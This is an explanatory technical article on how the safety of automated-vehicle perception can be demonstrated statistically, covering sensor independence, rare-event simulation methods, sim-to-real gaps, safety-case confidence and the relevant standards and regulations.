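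According to an article on MacSurfer, Mobileye argues that if each subsystem makes a sensing error less than once in 30,000 hours, both should err together no more than once in 30,000 × 30,000 hours, or about a billion hours. This calculation assumes the failures are independent, which the article says is far from clear.

The multiplication also gives the wrong units, square hours instead of hours. It makes sense if each hour counts as one trial and the system fails whenever both channels err in the same hour. This assumption is very cautious for independent errors. If each error lasted one second, independent errors would overlap only once in about 1.6 trillion hours. The billion-hour claim therefore allows some dependence, but only if, when one channel errs, the other errs at the same time in no more than about one case in 30,000. In the nuScenes data, the corresponding figure for nearby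 objects was one in three, though for single frames and much weaker detectors.

Separate channels have advantages that do not depend on the multiplication. The car can keep driving safely on one channel if the other breaks down, and engineers can examine each one on its own. Engineers must still reassess the two channels together after updating the camera network, because the new version may fail on the same objects that the radar and lidar miss. Keeping the channels apart may also reduce accuracy. In Cao and colleagues' tests, combining the two detectors' finished results gave an average precision of 66.7%, while four networks that merged the sensor data earlier reached 67.3% to 72.1%.

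### Why showing independence takes as many encounters

A team that wants to claim a joint failure probability of 10⁻⁸ has to show that the lidar channel fails in at most one in 10,000 of the encounters in which the camera channel fails. By the usual rule, this takes 3 / 10⁻⁴ = 30,000 camera failures, with the lidar channel working every time. The camera channel fails once in 10,000 encounters, so collecting those failures takes

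> 30,000 × 10,000 = 3 × 10⁸ encounters

This is the same number as for testing the pair directly, because both are tests for joint failures in the same kind of driving. Splitting the calculation into two steps therefore cannot reduce the number.

A weaker claim doesn't change this. Showing that the lidar channel fails in at most 10% of camera failures takes about 30 camera failures, or 300,000 encounters, the same number as directly testing whether the rate of joint failure is below 10⁻⁵. The first calculation needed fewer encounters only because it was based on the assumption that the two channels fail independently.

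Gottschalk and colleagues reach the same conclusion for the correlation. Even if the true correlation is zero, the number of trials needed to show that it is small enough is 2.7 to 13.8 divided by the system's limit, depending on the confidence level. For the direct test, the number is 3.0 to 9.2 divided by the same limit. Berk and colleagues also concede that their method shifts the problem to demonstrating a low correlation, and they expect this to require more test driving.

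### Physical arguments and provoked failures

Evidence for independence must therefore come from sources other than ordinary driving. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a review of ways to reduce testing, says that a team must either verify that its channels are independent or include the dependence in its statistical model.

Physics gives one reason to expect sensors to fail independently. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) holds that some pairs of sensors have "completely non-correlated errors". Bad weather affects a camera but hardly affects radar, while irrelevant metal objects can confuse radar but not a camera. Fog and heavy rain affect both cameras and lidar, but the paper predicts that the camera will miss an object while the lidar will report one that isn't there. Berk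 and colleagues claim more modestly that sensors with different measuring principles should be only weakly dependent.

These arguments concern the sensors, but failures can also start in the software that interprets their data. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives the example of a stationary object, which radar and lidar algorithms both sometimes struggle to distinguish from the background, so both may miss it at once. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds frozen or delayed data and calibration errors, which can misalign the sensors' measurements while every sensor appears to work normally. Networks trained on the same labels may also share the gaps in those labels.

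A common cause does not have to be frequent to matter. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on safety systems at the Large Hadron Collider, separates it from the remaining independent failures. If *c* is the probability that a common cause defeats both channels, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are their failure probabilities otherwise, then

> joint failure probability = *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*₁*p*₂

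If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are both 10⁻⁴, a common cause that occurs once in a million encounters raises the probability that both channels fail from 10⁻⁸ to about 10⁻⁶. To support the 10⁻⁸ figure, a physical argument would have to rule out every common cause that occurs as often as once in about 100 million encounters. It can more plausibly support a modest claim, for example that the second channel works in at least nine out of ten cases.

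The other source is a test that deliberately makes one channel fail. Engineers can dazzle the camera, spray it with water or show it objects it is known to miss, and count how often the lidar channel fails too. At one provoked failure a minute, they could collect 30,000 camera failures in 500 hours, whereas collecting that many without provoking them would take 300 million encounters.

However, the provoked failures must resemble the natural ones. The probability that the lidar channel fails when the camera channel does is an average over all causes of camera failure, weighted by how often each occurs. Suppose 1% of natural camera failures involve people under dark, wet blankets, and the lidar channel also misses half of these people. The average is then at least 0.005, fifty times the required one in 10,000, and tests that dazzle the camera would not reveal this. A target of 10% is much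 easier to meet. A team could meet it even if 5% of camera failures had untested causes and the team assumed that the lidar channel always fails in those cases.

### Estimating sensor reliability without labels

Redundant sensors can also be checked against each other, which could replace some of the expensive labelling. Berk and colleagues describe a method that uses unlabelled fleet data. At any moment, a small area near the car either contains an object or doesn't. The truth is unknown, but each sensor reports yes or no. The method estimates the detection and false alarm probabilities that best explain how often each combination of reports occurs.

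Suppose, for simplicity, that every object reported by both the radar and the lidar is real. If the camera also reports 9,900 of 10,000 such objects, its detection probability is about 99%. This holds only if the camera is no more likely to miss objects that the other sensors miss than objects that they both report.

The method can therefore overlook the failures that matter most. If all three sensors miss 50 of 10,000 real objects for a common reason, and each independently misses 1% of the rest, the reports for those 50 objects look the same as reports of empty road. A model that assumes independence would estimate the rate of joint misses at one in a million, when the true rate is one in 200.

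With three sensors, the data cannot test that assumption. The eight possible combinations of reports give seven independent frequencies, and the model has seven unknowns: three detection probabilities, three false alarm probabilities and the share of moments with an object. This leaves no spare frequencies to check the model against. Five sensors give 31 frequencies for 11 unknowns, which helps, but a team still has to choose a form for the dependence. *Reliability Assessment of Safety-Critical Sensor Information*, the 2019 paper by Berk and colleagues that introduced the method, identifies checking the statistical model without a reference truth as the main challenge.

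Berk and colleagues first tested the method on simulated data. Results on real data are mixed. *Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities without Ground Truth* (2021) compared the method's estimates for five sensors with results from a high-resolution lidar and human labels. The estimates had the right order of magnitude but did not match exactly. In *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth* (2023), Kryda, Qiu and colleagues obtained close estimates on Waymo's public dataset, but the estimates were not robust to changes in the method's settings.

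That may be accurate enough to notice that one sensor in a fleet is getting worse, but it is too coarse for a safety limit, where a factor of ten can decide whether the car passes. To find joint misses, people also have to label moments when no sensor reported anything, and most of those moments show only empty road.

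## Estimating rare failures by simulation and extrapolation

Road tests consist mostly of encounters that any detector would pass. In a simulator, testers can concentrate on hard encounters, such as pedestrians in front of a low sun. The detector then fails far more often than it would on the road, so testers have to correct the measured failure rate.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes this correction by giving each failure a weight. If *r*(*x*) is the probability of encounter *x* on the road and *t*(*x*) is its probability in the test, the weight is

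> *w*(*x*) = *r*(*x*) / *t*(*x*)

An encounter that is 50 times as common in the test as on the road counts as one-fiftieth of a failure. With *N* simulated encounters, or runs,

> estimated failure probability = (1/*N*) × sum of the weights of all failed runs

The estimate is correct on average if the test can produce every encounter in which the detector fails. Its variance is

> (1/*N*) × [expected value of *w*², counting successful runs as 0, − *p*²]

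If the test matches the road, every weight is 1 and this becomes *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*, the variance of plain random sampling.

Suppose that 1% of encounters involve a low sun, and that the detector fails in 5% of these and never otherwise. Its failure probability is then 0.0005. The table compares two tests of 10,000 runs.

| | Plain random sampling | Half of the runs in low sun |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in low sun | 100 | 5,000 |
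| Expected failures | 5 | 250 |
| Weight of each failure | 1 | 0.02 |
| Average estimate | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Standard error | 0.00022 | 0.00003 |

Plain sampling would need about 510,000 runs to be as precise. The ideal test would contain only failures, in their natural proportions, so every weight would equal *p* and a single run would give *p* exactly, but designing that test requires already knowing *p*.

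### Learning where the failures are

Testers can approximate the ideal step by step. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) ran simulations in batches, shifting the test conditions after each batch towards those of its most dangerous runs. They simulated six cars on a Californian motorway and varied the cars' speeds, starting positions and the other drivers' behaviour. A run counted as dangerous if the *time to collision*, the time left before two vehicles would hit each other at their current speeds, fell below a threshold. One of the two systems they tested included a neural network that steered from rendered camera images. For this system, the method produced up to 18 times as many dangerous runs as plain sampling.

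The other system ran faster because it did not use a camera, so O'Kelly and colleagues could check the method against 1.3 million plain runs. At a threshold of 0.19 seconds, plain sampling gave a probability of 0.00133 and importance sampling gave 0.00108, about 2.5 standard errors lower. They had tuned the method for rarer events, so it may have missed some of the milder ones. Their comparison of equal numbers of runs also leaves out the 500,000 runs used to find the right test conditions.

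In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng and colleagues (2023) reported speeding up testing by 1,000 to 100,000 times. They trained virtual drivers to behave dangerously at critical moments and tested a real car among them on a track. The car's sensors could not detect the virtual vehicles, so the speed-up applies to testing its driving decisions rather than its perception.

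### Splitting a rare event into likelier steps

*Adaptive multilevel splitting*, also known as subset simulation, approaches a collision through a series of closer and closer calls:

1. Testers run a batch of random simulations and record the shortest time to collision in each.
2. They set a level that, for example, the most dangerous 10% of runs fall below.
3. They discard the other runs and replace them with copies of the dangerous ones.
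4. They make small random changes to each copy, keeping only changes that leave it below the level and that respect how often each situation occurs on the road.
5. They set a new, lower level and repeat until the level reaches a collision.

The collision probability is the product of the shares:

> *P*(collision) = *P*(below level 1) × *P*(below level 2, given below level 1) × …

Six levels with a probability of 10% each give an overall probability of one in a million. With 1,000 independent runs per level, the standard error would be about 23% of the estimate, and plain sampling would need more than 18 million runs to match that precision. In practice the reduction in runs is smaller, because copies resemble their originals and making them different enough takes extra runs.

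Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, applied splitting to OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, with its vision networks processing simulated images. About one run in 10,000 failed by coming within 0.1 seconds of a collision, or one failure every 1,250 miles. For these failures, splitting reduced the variance by up to ten times compared with the same number of plain runs. For events more common than one in 1,000, plain sampling was more efficient. An importance sampler trained on the failures found by splitting reduced the variance about a hundredfold, even after counting the runs needed to train it. The reference value for the failure rate came from about 160,000 plain runs, and so only about 16 failures, which makes it uncertain by roughly a quarter.

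Many of the failures occurred in direct sunlight or heavy rain. In one crash, the vision system correctly assigned a large uncertainty to the position of the car ahead, but the planning software used this information poorly and the simulated car accelerated into the one ahead. Testing the vision network alone would not have revealed this problem. The simulated car had no radar and no attentive driver, so the result does not represent OpenPilot's crash rate on the road.

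### From near misses to collisions

Extreme value theory estimates the probability of a collision from near misses alone, so it also works on road recordings without a single crash. An analyst chooses a threshold, such as a time to collision of one second, and measures how far below it each near miss falls. If the threshold is extreme enough, these distances approximately follow a *generalised Pareto distribution* under fairly general conditions:

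> probability that a near miss falls more than *y* below the threshold ≈ (1 + ξ*y*/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ determines how slowly the probability falls for extreme events. When ξ is 0, the formula becomes e^(−*y*/σ).

Suppose 300 of 100,000 encounters fall below one second and σ is 0.1 seconds. A collision corresponds to a time of zero, so *y* is 1.

| ξ | Collision probability per encounter |
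|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.1 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ |

With 300 near misses, the 95% interval for ξ extends about 0.11 to either side of the estimate. If the estimate is 0, the data are therefore consistent with both one collision every 340,000 encounters and no collisions at all.

The method also assumes that collisions are more extreme versions of near misses. This is plausible for a car that brakes slightly late, but a car whose detector misses a pedestrian completely does not brake at all, and its earlier near misses may provide no evidence about that failure. Splitting has a similar weakness, because a detector that works perfectly until it fails completely gives the search no intermediate levels to follow. In Norden and colleagues' simulations, the probability of an event dropped steeply at around one second, so a curve fitted to milder events could easily have had the wrong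 shape.

### Narrow intervals around wrong answers

The detector that fails in low sun might also miss everyone in a dark coat in front of a dark hedge. If these encounters make up one in 2,000 of the total and never occur in low sun, the true failure probability rises to 0.001.

A team that knows only about the sun might put 9,900 of its 10,000 runs there and 100 elsewhere. There is a 95% chance that none of the 100 includes a dark coat in front of a hedge. The team would then typically report an estimate of 0.0005 with a 95% interval from about 0.00046 to 0.00054, which excludes the true value. In most of the remaining cases, one such failure appears with a weight of 99 and raises the estimate to about 0.01, ten times too high. Almost every estimate is therefore badly wrong, even though the estimates average to the true value over many repetitions. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through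 Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) warns more generally that importance sampling can fail when the test distribution does not cover the target well.

Drawing half of the runs at random from normal driving conditions caps each run's weight at 2, which limits how much any single run can skew the estimate. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with a guarantee for finite samples.

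However, importance sampling tests some encounters more often by testing others less often, and the unknown failures may be among the latter. Without evidence about where the detector does not fail, a test with no failures needs at least as many runs under importance sampling as under plain sampling, about 3,000 for a limit of 0.001. Reducing that number requires knowledge of the detector, which has to be justified in the safety argument.

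The weights also rely on exposure estimates, and the interval does not widen if these are wrong. O'Kelly and colleagues had to learn *r*(*x*) for the behaviour of other drivers from motorway videos, and they say the resulting probability is meaningful only if that model is accurate.

A search can also find failures without estimating how likely they are. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck as another vehicle cut in ahead (*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*). They added random errors to the other vehicle's position instead of running a perception network. The truck did not crash in 2,000 plain runs. A learning program that chose errors to cause crashes did so in 94.6% of 300 runs, though the crashes tended to follow one pattern. A second program, designed to find more varied failures,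 caused nine crashes in 300 runs.

None of these percentages is the probability of failure on the road. Warner and colleagues argue that the truck should be at least as safe with any sensor whose errors are no larger than the assumed ones. This may not hold if real errors last longer than the assumed ones. The assumed errors also never hide the other vehicle completely.

### Differences between simulated and real sensor data

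Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) write in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* that a simulator creates false confidence if it hides failures that happen on the road, and false alarms if it produces failures that don't. More runs reduce the random error in the simulated failure rate, but they do not correct errors in the simulator itself. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, only 61 used more than one of four kinds of measure: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes.

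Simulated camera images can differ greatly from real ones. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports a structural similarity between the two of 0.21 for obstacles and 0.23 for lanes, on a scale where 1 means identical. The paper attributes poor driving in ordinary simulated scenes to this mismatch. Images from mixed reality, which adds virtual elements to a physical test, were closer to the real ones.

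Part of the gap between simulated and real results may come from changing the sensor. *DriveE2E* (2025) compared a detector's results on simulated and real data and attributed the loss of accuracy more to the sensor data than to the surroundings. It notes that similar losses occur between two real datasets recorded with different vehicles and sensors.

Synthetic images that look realistic may still make a perception network respond differently than real images do. In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) used ten image generators to make synthetic counterparts of 96 real street images, then ran three fixed networks on both versions. One network marks the area where a car can drive. With the standard generator, the areas it marked in the real and synthetic images overlapped by 38% on average. The highest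 overlap, 58%, came from a generator whose images Safaei and colleagues classed as visual failures.

They also estimated which parts of each image had determined the network's answer. On 60 further pairs from other scenes, how well the answers agreed was practically uncorrelated with how well these parts agreed. A network can therefore give the same answer on a real image and its synthetic counterpart for different reasons, so testers have little basis for assuming that it will also fail on the same encounters in simulation and in reality.

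### Combining many simulated tests with few real ones

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, divide the difference between simulated and real-world failure estimates into three parts: random error in the simulation, random error in the road test, and the simulator's bias. In their invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%). An improved simulator produces 58 in 2,000 (2.9%), enough to show with 95% confidence that the two rates differ by less than two percentage points. Running 50,000 simulations then gives a 95% interval of 2.7% to 3.0% for the near-miss rate.

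That interval describes the simulated failure rate. If the simulator may be wrong by two percentage points in either direction, the real rate could be from 0.7% to 5.0%. The 500 road scenarios alone give 1.8% to 5.0%, so the simulations add nothing to this estimate. Zhao and colleagues also warn that when failures are rare, a small road sample will usually contain none, and an inaccurate simulator can then pass the comparison.

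A better method pairs each real drive with a simulation of the same situation. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use the estimate

> average of (*F* − β*G*) over the real drives + average of β*G* over extra simulations

where *F* is the real result, *G* is the simulated one and β sets how much the estimate relies on the simulator. The first average corrects the simulator's bias. With *n* real drives, *k* extra simulations and a correlation ρ between real and simulated results, the best β multiplies the variance by

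> 1 − ρ²*k* / (*k* + *n*)

Combining 138 real drives with 781 extra simulations gave as much information about the average distance to the nearest vehicle at intersections as 807 real drives. The simulator had reconstructed the recorded scenes, and its results had a correlation of 0.995 with the real ones. In a test of a walking robot, where the correlation was 0.07, simulation saved almost no real trials.

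Rare failures are closer to the second case. If a simulator reproduces half of the real failures and adds an equal number of false ones, the correlation between simulated and real outcomes is about 0.5, and even unlimited simulation reduces the variance of the estimate by only a quarter. Luo and colleagues say that their method covers average performance and that they leave rare, severe events to other tests. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) uses a related estimate whose confidence interval is valid for any number of trials. It reduced the number of real trials needed by 20% to 25%, though it was tested on robots that handle objects rather than on cars.

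For a strict failure limit, the same pairs give a simple bound, by the same reasoning as for a retrained network:

> real failure probability ≤ simulated failure probability + probability of a real failure that the simulation misses

Enough simulation can bound the first term very tightly. Bounding the second term requires real encounters, and a limit of 0.001 still takes at least 3,000 pairs with no failure that the simulation missed. A road test without failures would take as many encounters, but with pairs, a real failure doesn't lengthen the test if the simulator reproduces it.

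Simulation can save more real testing when it starts after the perception step. Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, expect it to replace much of the real testing of components that are mainly software, but not of sensors, whose interaction with the real world is hard to reproduce. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) describes *perception error models*, which generate errors with realistic statistics without needing realistic images. A team can measure a detector's errors on real recordings, insert similar errors into simulated traffic, and count how often they lead to a crash. This gives the crash rate in Salay and colleagues' template, but the error rate still has to come from real encounters. The inserted errors must also match the real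 ones in how long they last and which objects they affect.

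## Assembling and judging the safety argument

A safety case connects the separate results to one claim about the vehicle. It is usually a tree, with that claim at the top, narrower claims that together imply it in the middle, and test reports and other evidence at the bottom. A reviewer has to check both the evidence and the steps between the claims.

### From the evidence to the top claim

The top claim in the braking example was that the vehicle would have fewer than 10⁻⁵ collisions with stationary objects per kilometre, which required a failure probability below 0.001 per encounter. Suppose a team has the following hypothetical results.

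| Quantity | Evidence | Upper bound | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in the lane | None in 530 km | 0.01 per km (99.5%) | The surveyed roads are typical of the car's driving |
| Failures without a timely warning | 9 in 30,000 encounters | 0.00057 (97.5%) | The encounters are independent and randomly chosen |
| Wrong labels | None in 23,100 checked encounters | 0.0002 (99%) | The reviewers notice every wrong label |
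| Encounters outside the domain | None in 30,000 | 0.00015 (99%) | The share does not grow after release |

The last three bounds add up to 0.00092 per encounter, just under the limit. Multiplying by 0.01 objects per kilometre gives 9.2 × 10⁻⁶ collisions per kilometre. The four error allowances add up to 5%, so the team can state the top claim with 95% confidence. Wrong labels and use outside the domain take up 35% of the limit, although the reviewers found no instance of either.

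The tree needs other branches too. The test leaves out failures that came with a warning, so the team must show that the car responds safely to warnings. False alarms need their own limit and their own test. The last assumption in the table needs a plan for field monitoring, with a threshold at which the team withdraws the claim.

### Confidence in the number and in its assumptions

The 95% covers only the luck of sampling. Suppose an assessor thinks there is an 80% chance that all the assumptions hold, and that the claim has a 95% probability of being true if they do. Then

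> probability that the claim is true ≥ 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76

Suppose a safety claim has a 95% probability of being true if all its assumptions hold, and there is an 80% probability that they do. The claim could still be true if an assumption fails, so its overall probability lies between 76% and 96%. If the 95% is instead a classical confidence level, the same arithmetic gives how often the procedure produces a valid bound, which may be only 76% of the time.

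More testing hardly raises the guaranteed figure. Raising the statistical confidence to 99.99% lifts it from 76% to just under 80%, while raising confidence in the assumptions to 95% lifts it to about 90%. Small doubts about individual assumptions also add up. If five assumptions each have a 95% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold may be only 75%.

The result also depends on how dangerous the car would be if an assumption failed. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give a formula for this:

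> overall risk = *P* × risk if the argument is right + (1 − *P*) × risk if it is wrong

Here *P* is the probability that the argument is right. If *P* is 0.8, and the failure probability is 0.001 when the argument is right and 0.01 when it is wrong, the overall failure probability is 0.0028, most of which comes from the 20% chance that the argument is wrong.

In their safety case templates for autonomous systems with learned components, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) separate statistical doubt from doubt about assumptions, then combine the two in an explicit step. They say that how to combine them properly is a research topic. In practice, engineers often address the doubts one by one until none seems significant, and leave the original number unchanged.

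### Confidence arguments for test evidence

In *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019) identify six points in a safety case where developers need to provide a further argument. These arguments concern the assumptions about the domain and the other components, the component's performance target, the training process, the training data, the test data and the test results.

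They express the component's requirement as a contract: whenever an input satisfies the stated assumptions, the output must satisfy the stated guarantees with at least a required probability. A good test score supports the contract only if reaching that score implies that the component meets the required probability. Developers therefore have to answer four questions:

1. Can the test set reveal the faults that matter?
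2. Does it represent the domain?
3. Does the measured quantity correspond to the one in the contract?
4. Do the results carry over to the whole domain, including causes of failure that nobody has identified?

Burton and colleagues illustrate the first question with a small pedestrian detector. They looked for parts of the network that respond to the lower half of the body, then compared how those parts responded when that half was visible and when it was masked. In 383 street images from Munich, the ten parts they list had activation rates of 80% to 85% with the lower body visible and 5% to 25% with it masked. An overall test score would not reveal this reliance on legs, so the result is a good reason for separate tests with people behind pushchairs or parked cars. It does not show that the detector misses such people, because the researchers chose these parts for responding to lower bodies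 and did not report how many masked pedestrians the network missed.

Failure counts are one of four kinds of evidence about a learned component. The others are tests for known weaknesses, such as sensitivity to blur; evidence that precautions during development worked, such as good coverage in the training data; and evidence that safeguards work while the vehicle is driving, such as a monitor's detection rate. Tests for blur and checks of the training data rarely yield a failure probability, but they can make an assumption behind the bound more credible. For example, if blur barely affects a detector, it is easier to believe that test results from clean lenses also apply to slightly dirty ones.

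### Calculating confidence

Some safety engineers assign a probability to every claim in the argument and combine them, level by level, into a probability for the top claim. The simplest rule is to multiply, but 100 independent claims at 99% each then give only 37%. Bloomfield and Rushby once recommended this rule, and adding up the doubts when claims are correlated. They no longer recommend either for general use, because the results are always very low and barely reflect how the argument works.

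Their new method combines confidence in claims according to how those claims support the one above. For claims about separate hazards, it takes an average weighted by each hazard's share of the risk. For two independent lines of evidence, it multiplies the doubts. In their example, testing leaves 5% doubt and an analysis of the program code leaves 10%, so the combined doubt is 0.5%. They then multiply the resulting 99.5% confidence by their confidence that the two lines are independent. If that is 90%, the result is 89.5%, which is lower than the 95% from testing alone. The rule in effect gives the claim no confidence if the lines are not independent, even though the reviewer could still rely on the stronger one.

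Graydon and Holloway examined 12 numerical methods for calculating confidence and found implausible results in all of them. In one example, confidence that a list of hazards was complete fell from 85% to 0.01%, but the calculated confidence in safety fell only from 89.5% to 86.4%. In another, ten claims at 95% confidence and one at 50% gave an average of 90.9%. If the weak claim concerned pedestrians at night, the average would hide the most important problem in the case.

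Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their reviewers first decide whether each claim is true, and would reject a claim at 50% before anyone calculated an average. This answers the example, but it makes that first decision more important than the calculation. They also describe how numbers can help or harm. A number would have prevented people from understanding "fair chance" differently before the Bay of Pigs invasion, but the calculated risks that managers relied on before the Challenger disaster left out much of what worried the engineers.

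The calculations take little time. Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, estimate that their own method would take 13 hours for a case with about 350 elements, and that two other numerical methods would take 14 and 26 hours. They assume that judging each piece of evidence takes five minutes, which accounts for 11 of the 13 hours. If each piece took an hour, as a labelling report easily could, their method would take about 134 hours.

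### Listing and rebutting doubts

Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 relies mainly on logic and criticism. Each claim must follow strictly from the claims below it, and any condition this requires is stated as a separate *side-claim*. For example, the step from "no failures in 2,995 encounters" to "a failure probability below 0.001 with 95% confidence" needs the side-claim that the encounters were independent and randomly chosen.

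Reviewers then look for *defeaters*, or reasons for doubt. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues distinguish two kinds. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as recordings in which the detector repeatedly misses cyclists. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to think the evidence does not support the claim, such as a lack of test drives in the rain. The developers must answer each defeater, change the system, or openly accept the doubt as a residual risk. The case is complete when no credible doubt remains that could change the decision.

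In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), even a numerical claim, such as 95% confidence that a system is more than 99.9% reliable, remains subject to doubts about its assumptions. This approach suits perception well, because most of the errors described in earlier sections arise in the assumptions.

Nobody knows whether the list of doubts about a safety argument is complete. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a score that gives the number of resolved doubts, or defeaters, out of the total, but nobody has defined how much each one should count. An argument can score 19 out of 20 and still be weak if the remaining doubt is that all the test drives took place in summer. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), which builds on Assurance 2.0, states that its own qualitative criteria are insufficient for complex evidence.

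Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, require near-complete understanding of how a system works, which nobody has for a large trained neural network. They address machine learning in separate work.

It makes sense to list the doubts about a safety argument before calculating anything. Rough probabilities are good enough to show which doubt matters most, even if nobody should trust the final percentage.

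### What standards and regulations require

Most of the relevant documents tell developers to justify a number or to show that they worked carefully, but do not set a failure probability for perception.

ISO 26262 deals with faults in vehicle electronics and software, while ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise even when everything works as designed, such as when a detector cannot cope with glare. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It covers inadequate outputs as well as systematic errors and random hardware errors, as Thomas and Conrad (2025) explain in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*. UL 4600 is an American standard for the safety cases of autonomous products.

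| Document | Numbers | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Limits for random hardware faults, such as 10⁻⁸ per hour at the strictest level, but no failure rate for software | Whether the development methods were good enough |
| ISO 21448 | Developers must set measurable acceptance criteria | The values, and how much testing supports them |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | No general failure rate for a learned component | The component's target and the evidence for it |
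| UL 4600 | No general pass mark | Whether the safety case is convincing |
| UN Regulation 157, automated lane keeping | Reaction times of a careful driver, for judging situations such as another car cutting in | How well the system handles other situations |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426, fully automated vehicles | 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, as an indication | Whether another measure is acceptable |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | None; vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers | How safe such drivers are |

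The European figure applies to the whole vehicle. Demonstrating it with driving data alone would take 30 million hours without a death, or more than three years for 1,000 vehicles driving continuously. The British criterion is stricter than a comparison with average drivers. A developer using either one still has to derive a limit per encounter from it.

The United Nations has also worked on a broader regulation for automated driving systems. It relies on a safety case, an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, and monitoring of vehicles in use.

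### Two published cases

SMIRK, the simulated pedestrian braking system, has one of the few complete public safety cases for a perception component. Borg and colleagues published its requirements, data, code and test results. The table shows results on separate verification images, with and without the second network, which rejects unfamiliar images.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With the second network |
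|---|---|---|---|
| Misses within 50 metres | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False alarms per image within 80 metres | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with more than one miss | 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone had too many false alarms. The second network corrected this but also rejected real pedestrians, so misses within 50 metres became almost 18 times as common. Borg and colleagues conclude that the complete component meets all its requirements, but their results table allows up to 3% of sequences to have more than one miss. The written requirement sets that limit at 1%, which the component exceeds.

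The averages also don't show where the misses are concentrated. Over all distances, the second network added 2,762 misses, 2,546 of which involved just one of the three simulated people in the verification data. The complete component missed 226 (22%) of 1,031 images of partly hidden pedestrians.

The results come without confidence intervals, and it is hard to see how anyone could calculate useful ones. The 208,884 images come mainly from about 1,850 scripted walks. If each walk counted as one trial, even a test with no failures would only put a 95% upper bound of about 0.16% on the failure rate. The scripts also cover a regular grid of speeds, angles and distances, so the percentages depend on that grid rather than on how often each combination occurs in real traffic.

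Borg and colleagues then tested the whole system in 25 simulated scenarios with a pedestrian. It began braking at the first opportunity every time but still hit the pedestrian twice. In one collision, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second. This happened even though perception worked perfectly, so a claim about the perception component cannot replace one about the whole vehicle.

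Thomas and Conrad report that the German safe.trAIn project considers a 1% chance of failing to respond to a hazard to be appropriate for driverless trains. About 300 hazard encounters without a failure would support a failure rate of 1% or lower at 95% confidence, but their review does not report such a test.

The right target for trains is disputed because estimates of human drivers' performance differ. Assuming one human error per 1,000 hours leads to a strict target. But a study that Thomas and Conrad cite found that even in good visibility, drivers can avoid only 30% of collisions with obstacles. That would justify a looser target, although a train's long stopping distance limits an automated system too. A fair comparison would assess detecting the obstacle separately from stopping in time.

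### Whether the component needs a number

Supporters of a quantified component claim argue that the top claim is also quantitative. Engineers cannot calculate how good the monitor or the second sensor has to be without knowing how often the detector fails. Field data can also refute a number more easily than a statement that the team followed a good process.

The opposing view is that testing cannot demonstrate the lowest failure rates, so the argument must rest mainly on other evidence, as it does for airliners. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, regulators can certify airliners because careful design and verification give them strong confidence before testing begins. Regulators also don't need assurance for the whole fleet's lifetime on the first day. They can accept a few aircraft for a few months, then use the safety record from those months to justify the next step.

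The earlier formula of Littlewood and Strigini shows how much a gradual release helps. After a million hours without a fatal failure, and with no other information, the chance of no fatal failure is 91% over the next 100,000 hours but only 1% over the next 100 million. The record can justify a small fleet long before it can justify a large one. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) proposes updating the safety case during operation, so that confidence rises slowly without violations and falls promptly after one. However, a gradual release still exposes the public to any remaining faults, and every software update makes the earlier record weaker evidence for the current system.

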